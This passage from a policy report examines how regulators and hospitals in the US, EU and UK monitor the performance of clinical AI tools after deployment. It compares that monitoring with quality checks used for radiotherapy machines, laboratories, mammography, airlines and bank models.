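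| Post-market surveillance regulations, Great Britain | Manufacturer | Report serious incidents | Same deadlines as in the EU |
| UK rules on medical radiation | Hospital | Keep an inventory of equipment, including software | Always up to date |
| NHS standard DCB0160, England | Hospital | Assess and manage the clinical risks of health software | Before introduction and throughout use |
| UK Yellow Card scheme | Clinicians and patients | Report suspected problems | Voluntary |

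The deadlines for reporting incidents are short, but they run only from when someone realises that an incident has happened. Suppose the pneumothorax tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, as in the earlier example. The tool has always missed some patients, so staff can't tell from a single miss that anything has changed, and a radiologist will usually spot the collapsed lung before the patient comes to harm. The hospital could meet every reporting deadline without learning that the tool had got worse.

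### Duties after FDA clearance

After FDA clears a device, the US manufacturer has to investigate complaints about it. A manufacturer that corrects or recalls a device to reduce a risk to health normally has to tell FDA within 10 working days. FDA can also order studies of some higher-risk devices in use. But no general rule requires the manufacturer of a cleared AI tool to measure the tool's sensitivity again once hospitals have bought it. An authorised change control plan covers only the updates the manufacturer intends to make, so it may not reveal that an unchanged model is failing on new patients.

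US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Reporting malfunctions that harmed nobody is voluntary. A radiologist who catches a device's dangerous error before it harms a patient therefore usually has no legal duty to report it outside the hospital.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. The request, which created no new duties, covered the choice of measures, the sources of data and the changes that should trigger a closer look.

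### ECRI's contract and reporting network

FDA has also given a contract to ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, according to a November 2026 statement by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the method, which would track the devices' performance over time where clinicians use them. Schabacker did not name any hospitals or give a timetable or the contract's value.

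ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. The network can collect only problems that somebody noticed. Monitoring a device's performance across hospitals could also reveal a gradual decline, and combine the small numbers of confirmed cases that each hospital collects. This will work only if hospitals supply a reference standard as well as the number of X-rays a tool flagged.

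### Software outside US device regulation

Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including purely administrative software and some decision support for health professionals. Decision support qualifies only if it does not analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support keeps the second condition, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

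A pneumothorax detector is therefore a device, while a tool that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes and shows its reasoning may not be. The makers of software that is not a device do not have to report incidents to the FDA, and the device rules do not require hospitals to report injuries involving it.

The exclusion is based on the assumption that a professional who can check a recommendation will do so. The Pakistani trial gives reason to doubt this, because flawed GPT-4o advice misled even physicians who had AI training. A manufacturer can qualify for the exclusion without measuring how often clinicians catch its tool's mistakes.

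A doctor can also describe a case to a general chatbot that its maker never intended for medical use. Such a chatbot usually falls outside device law in all three places, because that law depends largely on what the maker intends a product to do. The hospital is then the only organisation likely to check how its doctors use the chatbot.

### FDA's discussion of generative AI

A language-model tool can perform many tasks, so it is hard to confine to one intended use. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and sets no duties. But Mondaq reports that the director of FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence has said the agency aims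 to issue formal guidance.

The FDA suggests rating each device on two scales. One measures how independently the device acts, from giving information to prescribing a drug, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also suggests assessing a device's competency before it reaches patients, an idea loosely based on how doctors are trained and examined. The assessment would start with benchmark tests, followed by clinical confirmation.

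A third idea would affect hospitals most. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale, and to rely more on monitoring afterwards. Patients might get useful tools sooner. But hospitals already struggle to monitor the tools they have. Unless FDA makes someone responsible for the extra monitoring, patients could end up with tools that are backed by weaker evidence and get little checking once in use.

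Monitoring may also have to cover a model from a company that the hospital has never dealt with. A manufacturer can build its device on another firm's general language model, and the device's answers may change when that firm updates the model. National Law Review reports that FDA's paper raises the need to monitor both the manufacturer's model and the underlying general model.

FDA will soon have to decide on products such as Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026, both received FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the device. As with draft notes, auditors would have to look for omissions, here by comparing the draft reports with the X-rays.

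### Certification of hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has developed voluntary standards with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. Their 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, tells hospitals to match their monitoring of AI tools to risk, but does not specify how often to check them. It recommends checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than tools for administration or documentation.

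Treating documentation tools as low-risk is questionable, because a later doctor could rely on a mistake like the wrong drug doses in Duke's discharge summaries. A hospital would judge a tool's risk better by asking what could happen if someone acted on its worst plausible error.

The guidance also recommends that hospitals report AI safety events to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns and share lessons without identifying the hospital. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI want this reporting to be voluntary, partly because they fear that regulation could hold back innovation. Confidentiality may encourage some hospitals to report, but hospitals' own incident reports already miss many events, so the organisation would receive incomplete data.

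On 27 May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (2026) released playbooks that turn this guidance into a set of basic controls. They cover eight areas, including risk assessment, managing outside suppliers, and training. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop them. Hospitals can use them to prepare for a voluntary certificate that the Joint Commission launched the following week.

Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission's certification is for hospitals and health systems and does not validate individual AI tools. The certification standards include monitoring, so a certified hospital should at least have a process for finding faults. But it could have a policy, a committee and trained staff and still use a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases, so certification is not evidence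 to patients or buyers that any particular tool works.

### Human oversight and monitoring in the EU

EU law gives hospitals more explicit duties. The AI Act, which regulates AI across the economy, applies to medical tools alongside the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The Act treats a medical tool as high-risk if the MDR requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets this condition because the MDR normally puts it in class IIa or higher.

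Three articles of the Act divide the work of overseeing a high-risk tool. (The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".)

- Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the tool.
- Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital must monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people at risk, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer and the authorities.
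- Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, including data that hospitals provide. It can build this into the surveillance that the MDR already requires.

Articles 26 and 72 together create a feedback loop, since hospitals have to pass on what they find and manufacturers have to analyse it. But hospitals monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so their monitoring depends heavily on what the manufacturer writes. Instructing a radiology department to review 85 confirmed cases a year creates a real check, unlike instructing it to "remain vigilant".

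Article 14 has a similar weakness. It requires tools to help people stay aware of automation bias but does not set the share of the tool's errors those people must catch. A hospital could train its radiologists, give them the power to override the tool and still not know what share of its errors they correct.

The hospital also has to keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months. Six months is too short for many audits, since a small hospital may need more than a year to collect enough confirmed cases. Other laws may require longer storage, but a hospital should base its own retention period on when it expects to learn the outcomes.

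### Dates and changes to the AI Act

Most of these duties have not started. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final text appeared on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later.

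Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) gives two start dates for the duties on high-risk systems: 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product law, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes software that triages emergency patients, so a hospital with such a tool should check whether the earlier date applies.

The Omnibus delayed the duties for medical devices by one year from 2 August 2027, the date the original Act had set for AI in regulated products. Some accounts exaggerate the delay, including MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026), which gives the earlier date as 2 August 2026. Tools on the market before the duties begin are largely exempt until the manufacturer significantly changes their design, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

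The Omnibus made two other changes that affect audits. The Act no longer requires hospitals and manufacturers to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy, only to take measures to support its development. Hospitals also gained a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and they meet strict safeguards. A hospital needs this kind of data to compare a tool's sensitivity between ethnic groups.

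Manufacturers wanted a bigger change. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, had argued for putting the AI requirements into the MDR so that companies would follow only one set of rules. It complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI was exempted after pressure from Germany while medical devices were not.

Medical devices got a more limited concession. The European Commission can limit particular AI Act duties for particular products where another law, such as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), already gives equivalent protection. It would do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and Council, and both bodies require the level of protection to stay the same.

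The rules may change again. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to adopt its position on a reform of the MDR. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the MDR and the AI Act, and asks the Commission to propose rules tailored to medical AI. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

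The committee's position is not law. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and it must adopt a position before negotiations with the Council can begin. A hospital that signs a contract lasting beyond August 2028 should therefore write the monitoring duties into that contract rather than rely on the Act alone.

### Safety reports under the Medical Device Regulation

The MDR already applies and sets the clearest intervals in EU law. For devices in class IIa or above, the manufacturer must write a periodic safety update report. The report summarises the data from use, any corrective action, and whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. It also estimates how many people use the device, which helps readers interpret the number of complaints.

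The class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a resulting decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A stroke detector would therefore need a report every year, while a tool whose errors are less dangerous might need one only every two years.

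In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would relax these intervals. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their reports every two years after the first year. Notified bodies would carry out surveillance audits of manufacturers every two years and could routinely do them remotely. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. Some software would move to a lower risk class.

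Less frequent reporting may be harmless for a device with a stable design and a long record, but it is riskier for AI tools because their performance can change when a hospital replaces a scanner. If a tool got worse just after one report, extra missed cases could build up for two years before the next. The manufacturer has to watch for problems between reports, so it may act much sooner, but only if hospitals send it the missed cases.

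### The United Kingdom

Stricter post-market surveillance regulations for medical device manufacturers took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. They require manufacturers to actively gather data on their devices in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules instead.

Great Britain's safety reports are much like the EU's, but its device classes differ. It inherited its classification rules from older EU law, which put much diagnostic software in class I. A manufacturer of class I software can usually declare for itself that it meets the requirements, and it needs to update its safety report only every three years. The same tool could be in class IIa in France, where a notified body would assess it and the manufacturer would have to produce a new report within two years.

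The MHRA has been planning to move more software into higher risk classes since it consulted on reform in 2021. It chose to introduce the surveillance rules first, then new rules on how devices reach the market. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, so most of the legal duties come from rules on devices, radiation and health software.

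Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, hospitals and other employers that carry out X-rays, CT scans or radiotherapy must keep an up-to-date inventory of their equipment, including relevant software. The regulations do not cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. An inventory that records version numbers would help auditors find out whether a change in results began with an update, but it would not show how well a tool performs.

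In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that introduces health software to identify the software's hazards, keep a record of them and appoint a suitably qualified clinician to oversee the work. The standard can cover tools that are not medical devices. But it concerns risk management, so a hospital could list "tool misses pneumothorax" as a hazard and name the radiologist's review as the safeguard without measuring how many of the tool's misses radiologists catch.

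Clinicians and patients can report a suspected problem with a device, including software, through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Reports from several hospitals could help the MHRA notice a fault that each hospital had treated as a one-off. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of Yellow Cards is a poor guide to how often a tool fails. Departments therefore have to do more than report problems if they follow the Royal College of Radiologists' advice to audit tools locally.

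### Who should carry the burden?

The clearest public argument over responsibility has come from the United States. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its generative AI paper and that they gave conflicting advice. The comments came from patients, care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

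Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

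The providers' argument is strong where the work is the same for every customer. If a manufacturer changes its model, it can test the new version once on a large, varied set of patients. Otherwise, hundreds of hospitals would have to repeat much of the work, and a small clinic may have neither the staff nor enough cases to do it. A manufacturer that had to pay for the harm its tool caused would also have more reason to look for faults.

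Industry is more concerned with how demanding the rules are. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports FDA's two scales but says the line between giving information and directing action is unclear. It wants worked examples and duties that rise gradually with risk. Otherwise, it argues, a small difference in how FDA describes a device could greatly change how the device is regulated, and companies would design products to stay just inside the easier category.

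The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general judgement of "competency", which could imply that a tool has human-like ability. This is sensible, because a tool that summarises records well may be poor at recognising an emergency. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help write the evaluation standards, and it asks FDA for examples of when shadow-mode results would be good enough to support a review. Its members include device manufacturers and health systems, so it represents more than just companies that sell AI.

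A more contentious proposal, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, is that a device's risk rating should reflect whether a human reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and how qualified that person is. If human review lowered the rating, the manufacturer might need to provide less evidence, and patients' safety would depend more on the reviewer. Provider groups that want developers held accountable have reason to resist this shift.

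The proposal's safety depends on how many errors reviewers catch. In the earlier example of two review teams, Team B let through twice as many of the tool's errors as Team A, although both teams would count as human review. Schabacker similarly questions how much protection a nominal review of AI-assisted X-rays gives, according to Health Data Management, because a brief glance at an image does not show the hospital how often its reviewers catch serious errors. FDA could address this by giving credit for human review only when someone has measured its correction rate in realistic use.

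Making manufacturers responsible for everything would not work either, because they cannot see when a hospital's night staff stop checking unflagged X-rays or when one portable machine starts producing false alarms. The Joint Commission and CHAI leave hospitals and suppliers to divide the monitoring in their contracts, which favours whichever side has more bargaining power. The EU's approach is more promising because it gives each side a legal duty, though it provides little detail. A US rule that made manufacturers responsible for performance would also have to require hospitals to tell them which patients turned out to be ill.

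## How other regulated settings check equipment, models and experts

Device law leaves hospitals and manufacturers to decide most of the details of how to check an AI tool. Some other settings have much more specific rules or professional guidance. The table compares five of these settings in the United States.

| Setting | What people check | How often | Who checks | Standard | After a failure |
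|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy machines | Radiation output, alignment and safety devices | Daily, monthly and yearly | Radiation therapists daily, a medical physicist monthly and yearly | The machine's own baseline, within set limits | Investigate, repair within days or stop treatment |
| Clinical laboratories | Control samples, and test samples from an outside organisation | Each day of testing, and usually three outside rounds a year | Laboratory staff, with outside marking | Samples with known values | Find the fault and recheck patients' results |
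| Mammography facilities | Radiologists' results | At least every 12 months | A radiologist at the facility | Pathology, with no pass mark | Record any follow-up, and tell patients if the risk is serious |
| Airlines | Pilots' skills, flight data and reported hazards | Captains every 6 to 12 months, flight data continuously | Examiners, the airline and NASA | Set manoeuvres and flight limits | Pilots cannot fly until they pass |
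| Banks | Models' design and results | No fixed interval | Objective experts | Real outcomes and the bank's own limits | Adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model |

### Radiotherapy machines

A linear accelerator treats cancer with a beam of radiation, and the dose it delivers should be within 5% of the prescribed dose. *Task Group 142 report* (Klein, Hanley and colleagues, 2009) lists the checks that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) recommends for these machines. These are guidelines rather than regulations, although some states require particular checks.

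Each morning a radiation therapist measures the radiotherapy machine's X-ray output, which should be within 3% of its baseline, and tests the positioning lasers and the door interlock. Once a month a medical physicist usually repeats the output check with better equipment and a limit of 2%. The yearly checks repeat some of the tests done when the machine was new, and require the output to be within 1% of an absolute standard.

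The AAPM guidance describes three levels of response. If a result changes suddenly but stays within the limit, treatment continues and staff look for the cause during routine checks. If a result is slightly over the limit, or keeps coming close to it, they investigate or arrange a repair within one or two working days. A failed safety interlock or a very large dose error stops treatment immediately.

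The AAPM's newer guideline, *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b* (Krauss, Balik and colleagues, 2023), leaves more to local judgement. It advises each hospital to do its own risk analysis and treat the listed tests as a minimum. Krauss and colleagues cite a survey in which 184 physicists scored the risk of 11 faults and reached no consensus. They also consider hardware and software faults less risky than human error and poor training, so they want machine tests to be efficient enough to leave time for other checks.

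An outside auditing organisation can also check a hospital's radiotherapy machines. It posts small dosimeters to the hospital, which gives them a known dose of radiation and sends them back. *Remote beam output audits* (Kry, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) analysed 210,167 results from four organisations and found that 0.63% were outside the 5% limit. *Beam Output Audit results within the EORTC Radiation Oncology Group network* (Hurkmans, Christiaens and colleagues, 2016) reported a figure of 0.4% for an earlier European series.

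These rates are per beam, and most institutions have many beams. In one large programme, 4.5% of institutions had at least one beam outside the limit in a given year, and 19% did over about eight years. Similarly, a hospital with 70 AI tools, each with a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a year, has about an even chance of at least one such fault that year.

Kry and colleagues also examined 29 confirmed calibration errors, 12 of which the first audit of the beam had missed. Eight of those 12 beams had been correct at first and gone wrong later, so no test at the time of purchase could have caught the errors. The other four had stayed within the limit but were too high or too low year after year, a pattern that a CUSUM chart is designed to detect.

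Some evidence suggests that these audits improve accuracy, but all of it is observational. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization have audited hospitals in low- and middle-income countries since 1969. *50 Years of the IAEA/WHO postal dose audit programme for radiotherapy* (Izewska, Bokulic and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of acceptable results rose from about 50% in the early years to 99%. *The IAEA/WHO TLD postal programme for radiotherapy hospitals* (2000) reports that 65% of hospitals passed their first audit, compared with more than 80% of those that had taken part before.

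Feedback from the audits may explain part of the improvement, but newer machines and better calibration methods also made results more accurate. Kry and colleagues also found improvement in their data but could not say what caused it.

A physicist can detect a 3% change in output in one morning because a dosimeter gives nearly the same reading every time. An AI tool's sensitivity has to be estimated from confirmed cases, and by the earlier formula a hospital would need about 840 of them to detect a fall from 90% to 87%. At one pneumothorax a day, that would take more than two years.

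Klein and colleagues recommend that two standard deviations of repeated measurements be smaller than the limit. In an audit of 85 confirmed cases, two standard deviations come to about 6.5 percentage points. By that rule, the hospital would need more cases to set a tighter limit.

The hospital can still do a daily check if it can run a fixed set of old images through the tool and see the raw scores. Unless the tool involves randomness, any change in the scores means the software or its settings have changed. Stanford does something similar with ChatEHR, though only when the underlying language model changes. The three levels of response transfer more easily, because they need only a measure with a known normal range, such as the weekly flag rate.

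Radiotherapy departments also review each patient's treatment plan before using it. According to *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*, Ford and colleagues found that most single checks were less than 50% effective. A physicist's chart review was the exception, at 67%. They recommended seven layers of checks to reach 97% effectiveness.

Seven checks that each caught 40% of errors would together catch about 97% (1 − 0.6⁷), but only if the checks failed independently. Two doctors who have seen the same AI output may miss the same error. To benefit from several checks, a hospital therefore has to hide the tool's output from at least some reviewers. Few hospitals can afford seven reviews of every X-ray.

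### Clinical laboratories

US laboratories must run control samples, whose values they already know, at least once on each day they test patients' specimens. A test that gives a number needs two controls of different concentrations, and a yes-or-no test needs one positive and one negative control, according to a comparison of federal and state rules by the Wadsworth Center (2021), New York State's public health laboratory. For some tests, a laboratory can choose a different schedule if it does a formal risk assessment and keeps checking that its plan works.

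If the testing process fails, inspectors ask whether the laboratory has re-evaluated every patient's result since the last acceptable control. If the laboratory runs controls daily, that is about one day's results. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day and audits its pneumothorax tool every quarter could have about 9,000 X-rays to reconsider after a failed audit.

Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a laboratory must also check a new test before relying on it, even if FDA has cleared the test and the laboratory has not modified it. Hospitals have no equivalent general duty for an FDA-cleared AI tool. A similar rule could work for hospitals with enough confirmed cases to verify the manufacturer's claims, for example from a period in shadow mode. Hospitals with few cases would have to pool them.

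The eCFR's *Standard* on calibration requires laboratories to calibrate their instruments at least as often as the manufacturer recommends. A similar rule for AI tools would work only if manufacturers stated a schedule and justified it.

Old X-rays with a settled diagnosis could serve as daily controls. Laboratories test controls at two concentrations because an instrument can be accurate at one level and wrong at another, so a hospital should include a small pneumothorax as well as an obvious one. But a stored X-ray skips the X-ray machine, while a laboratory control goes through the same instrument as patients' blood, so stored X-rays would not have revealed the effect of the Scottish mammography upgrade on new images.

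Draft notes from ambient scribes have no control sample with a single right answer. Laboratories sometimes lack control material too, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) then requires another way to detect immediate errors and monitor performance over time. Hospitals could apply the same principle by comparing a sample of notes with recordings.

The inspection manual of CMS, the federal agency that oversees laboratories, includes a standard for evaluating proficiency testing. In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends many laboratories the same samples without the answers. For most tests, laboratories receive five samples three times a year and must get at least four right each time. They must treat the samples like patients' specimens and may not compare results with each other before the deadline. Repeated failure can lead to compulsory training or, eventually, a ban on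 offering the test.

Five cases would be far too few to test an AI tool that gives yes-or-no answers. A tool that was right on only 70% of cases would get at least four out of five right 53% of the time. The organiser would need a much larger set, with diagnoses confirmed by later scans or pathology. It would also need new cases for each round, because manufacturers could train their tools on the old ones.

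If 50 hospitals run the same version of a tool on the same images with the same settings, they will normally get the same output, so circulating cases among them would reveal little more about the software than a single central test. The exercise would be more useful if each hospital's clinicians also read the cases, because local thresholds and how people respond to the tool vary.

Among the studies of AI monitoring, FAMOS comes closest to proficiency testing, but it does not qualify because its researchers did not compare the tools' outputs with known answers.

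A failed control shows that a check can catch a fault, but it is hard to estimate how many wrong results the laboratory system prevents. Nearly all US laboratories that do more than simple tests have to follow these rules, so there is no similar group for comparison.

### Mammography facilities

US mammography facilities must follow up every positive mammogram and compare the pathology results with the radiologist's report. At least once every 12 months, they have to calculate three figures for each radiologist and for the facility as a whole, as the eCFR specifies:

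- Positive predictive value is the percentage of patients with positive mammograms who are diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers diagnosed within a year of a positive screening result, per 1,000 patients screened.
- The recall rate is the percentage of screening mammograms that lead to a request for more images.

A designated radiologist reviews the figures, tells colleagues their results and records any follow-up. A new facility must start its first analysis within 12 months and can take another 12 months to complete it, because some diagnoses take time. This process is already close to an audit of an image reader, with pathology rather than a second opinion as the reference standard.

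But none of the three figures measures missed cancers. Suppose two facilities each screen 10,000 women, recall 1,000 and find 50 cancers. Of the women screened, 60 had cancer at the first facility and 100 at the second. The three figures would be identical, although the first facility found 83% of the cancers and the second only 50%. If a facility learns that a woman it imaged has cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms, but the regulation does not require it to search systematically for such cases.

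The regulation also sets no pass mark, so a radiologist with a very low detection rate can work at a facility that fully complies with the audit rule. Individual figures are unreliable because a radiologist who usually finds 5 cancers a year could easily find anywhere from 1 to 10 in a given year. According to Health Imaging's *FDA allows multiple mammo facilities to combine outcomes audits*, FDA has allowed some facilities to combine their results for the same radiologist, which should make these figures more reliable.

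There is no obvious US comparison group either, because every certified facility has to do the audit. The Cochrane trials suggest that giving radiologists their results probably helps a little, but they tested feedback in general rather than this audit. Inspection does not guarantee that radiologists receive the feedback. North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, asks for data on individual radiologists in its checklist but only recommends proof that all of them have reviewed the analysis.

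The rules for equipment are stricter. A medical physicist surveys each facility at least once a year. If a machine fails a test of radiation dose or of image quality on a phantom (an object that imitates a breast), the facility must fix it before examining anyone else. It has 30 days to correct some less urgent faults. A physicist must also evaluate a machine after installation or a major repair, before the facility uses it on patients. Accreditation bodies also review images from each facility at least every three years, according to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005).

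If poor quality creates a significant risk to health, FDA or the state can make a facility notify its patients and their doctors. A hospital could set a similar rule for itself, but it would need to know which version of an AI tool analysed each patient's images.

A facility could extend the yearly audit to an AI tool by treating the tool as an additional reader and calculating the same figures for it. It would need to record the tool's output separately from the radiologist's report, because a radiologist who compensates for a failing tool could otherwise hide the problem. The facility should also link its records to a cancer registry so that it can count interval cancers. The Royal College of Radiologists' pneumothorax protocol is similar, but it is an example for departments to adapt, not a legal requirement.

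Retesting before use is easier to copy. When a physicist checks a mammography system after an upgrade, the department could also compare the AI tool's flag rates before and after the change. This would require real patient images, since a tool trained on images of real breasts may not respond sensibly to a phantom.

### Airlines

Aviation collects information about errors in three main ways. The first is confidential reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter. People who report an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

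Airlines also review data recorded during flights. They can look for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep, even if the pilots didn't report it. These reviews are voluntary for airlines in the United States, and the FAA generally does not use the data to punish pilots.

Pilots also take regular tests. Under the FAA's standard rules, airline captains need a proficiency check every 12 months, plus another check or simulator training in the six months between. A pilot who fails cannot fly for the airline until passing a new check. Many airlines use an approved alternative programme with different intervals. Simulator training includes flying departures and arrivals by hand, so pilots practise without much of the automation they normally use.

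Airline accidents have become much rarer since these programmes began. Aircraft, navigation and air traffic control have improved too, so the trend cannot show how much any one programme contributed.

Confidential reporting would work for near misses with AI tools if clinicians could report them without fear of punishment and an outside organisation could compare reports from many hospitals. Duke Health's AI flag and ECRI's reporting network provide parts of such a system. Reporting would still miss errors that clinicians don't notice. A pilot usually knows about a near collision, but a radiologist who accepts a false negative may not learn of it for months.

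Krauss and colleagues used findings from RO-ILS, a national system for reporting radiotherapy incidents, when they updated their recommendations for routine tests. An AI reporting network could similarly identify faults for hospitals to include in their next audit.

Hospitals can copy airlines' reviews of flight data if their tools log every input, output and response, as the PACS-AI platform does. An airline can specify in advance what landing-approach speed is too fast, but a clinician's override of a tool is not in itself a sign of error.

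Seeded cases are like pilots' simulator tests in that nobody is harmed if the person fails. For such tests to work in a hospital, the cases have to look like ordinary work, and the hospital has to decide what happens to someone who does badly. Ten wrong outputs are too few to justify removing a radiologist from duty, so extra training and a second test would be fairer.

The case for practising without the tool depends on whether clinicians will have to take over. A pilot must be able to land if the autopilot fails, and an endoscopist who will work on days when the software is unavailable must be able to work without it. The Japanese hospital that had the tool in only half its rooms gave its endoscopists that practice. Practice cannot make up for a lack of warning, however. A pilot usually gets a warning when the autopilot disconnects, but a tool that misses a pneumothorax gives no sign that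 anyone should take over.

### Banks

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. From 2011, US regulators expected them to follow guidance called SR 11-7 and review each model at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2.

The new guidance is much looser. It sets no fixed interval for reviews, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

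Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes this impossible, they tell users about the model's limitations and may restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Once a model is in use, they compare its predictions with real outcomes and adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it if the results stay outside the bank's own limits. Banks should match the amount of work to how much depends on the model.

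Banks are also supposed to provide "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need three things:

- enough expertise to understand the model
- enough independence to judge it objectively
- enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change

Under the new guidance, the rigour of a model's review matters more than the bank's organisational structure, although people often describe banks as keeping a model's validators separate from its developers. The guidance still warns about conflicts of interest between the two groups. Its emphasis on rigour could help a small bank that cannot afford a separate department, but could also make it easier for a bank to accept a friendly review by the developer's close colleagues.

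The regulators based the revision on supervisory experience, comments from industry and changes in technology. They don't say how many bad decisions the earlier guidance prevented, so hospitals should treat effective challenge as a sensible principle whose benefits this evidence doesn't measure.

A hospital can apply the principle if it has someone who meets all three conditions. A data scientist who understands the sepsis model but can't get a meeting with the clinical director meets two at best. Duke's oversight of Scout is only partly independent, because the team that built the tool also reviews some of the test results. A small hospital could ask a specialist from another hospital to review its tool, if its own managers agreed in advance to respond to the findings.

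Banks should validate models from outside suppliers, even when they can't see the code, by studying the design, the development data and the results. They can do this themselves or hire someone else. A hospital could check the tools it buys in the same way if its contract gave it test access and logs.

Large banks also keep a list of their models and consider how several could fail together, for instance because they use the same data. A hospital whose sepsis and kidney-injury tools depend on the same laboratory feed could check both tools when the feed changes. Under the guidance, internal auditors judge whether the checking itself works, which is a separate job from validation. In a hospital, they could choose a few old audit findings and see whether anyone acted on them.

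Comparing predictions with outcomes has limits in banking too. If a bank refuses a loan because its model predicts default, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, a hospital that withholds treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome never learns how the patient would have responded. Appointing an independent validator does not by itself solve this problem, because the validator sees the same incomplete outcomes.

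SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these tools, and the OCC says the regulators plan to ask for comments on them. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners review how banks use "super intelligence", but it sets no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America. US bank guidance therefore does not yet offer a detailed method that hospitals could borrow to check ambient scribes or language-model advisers.
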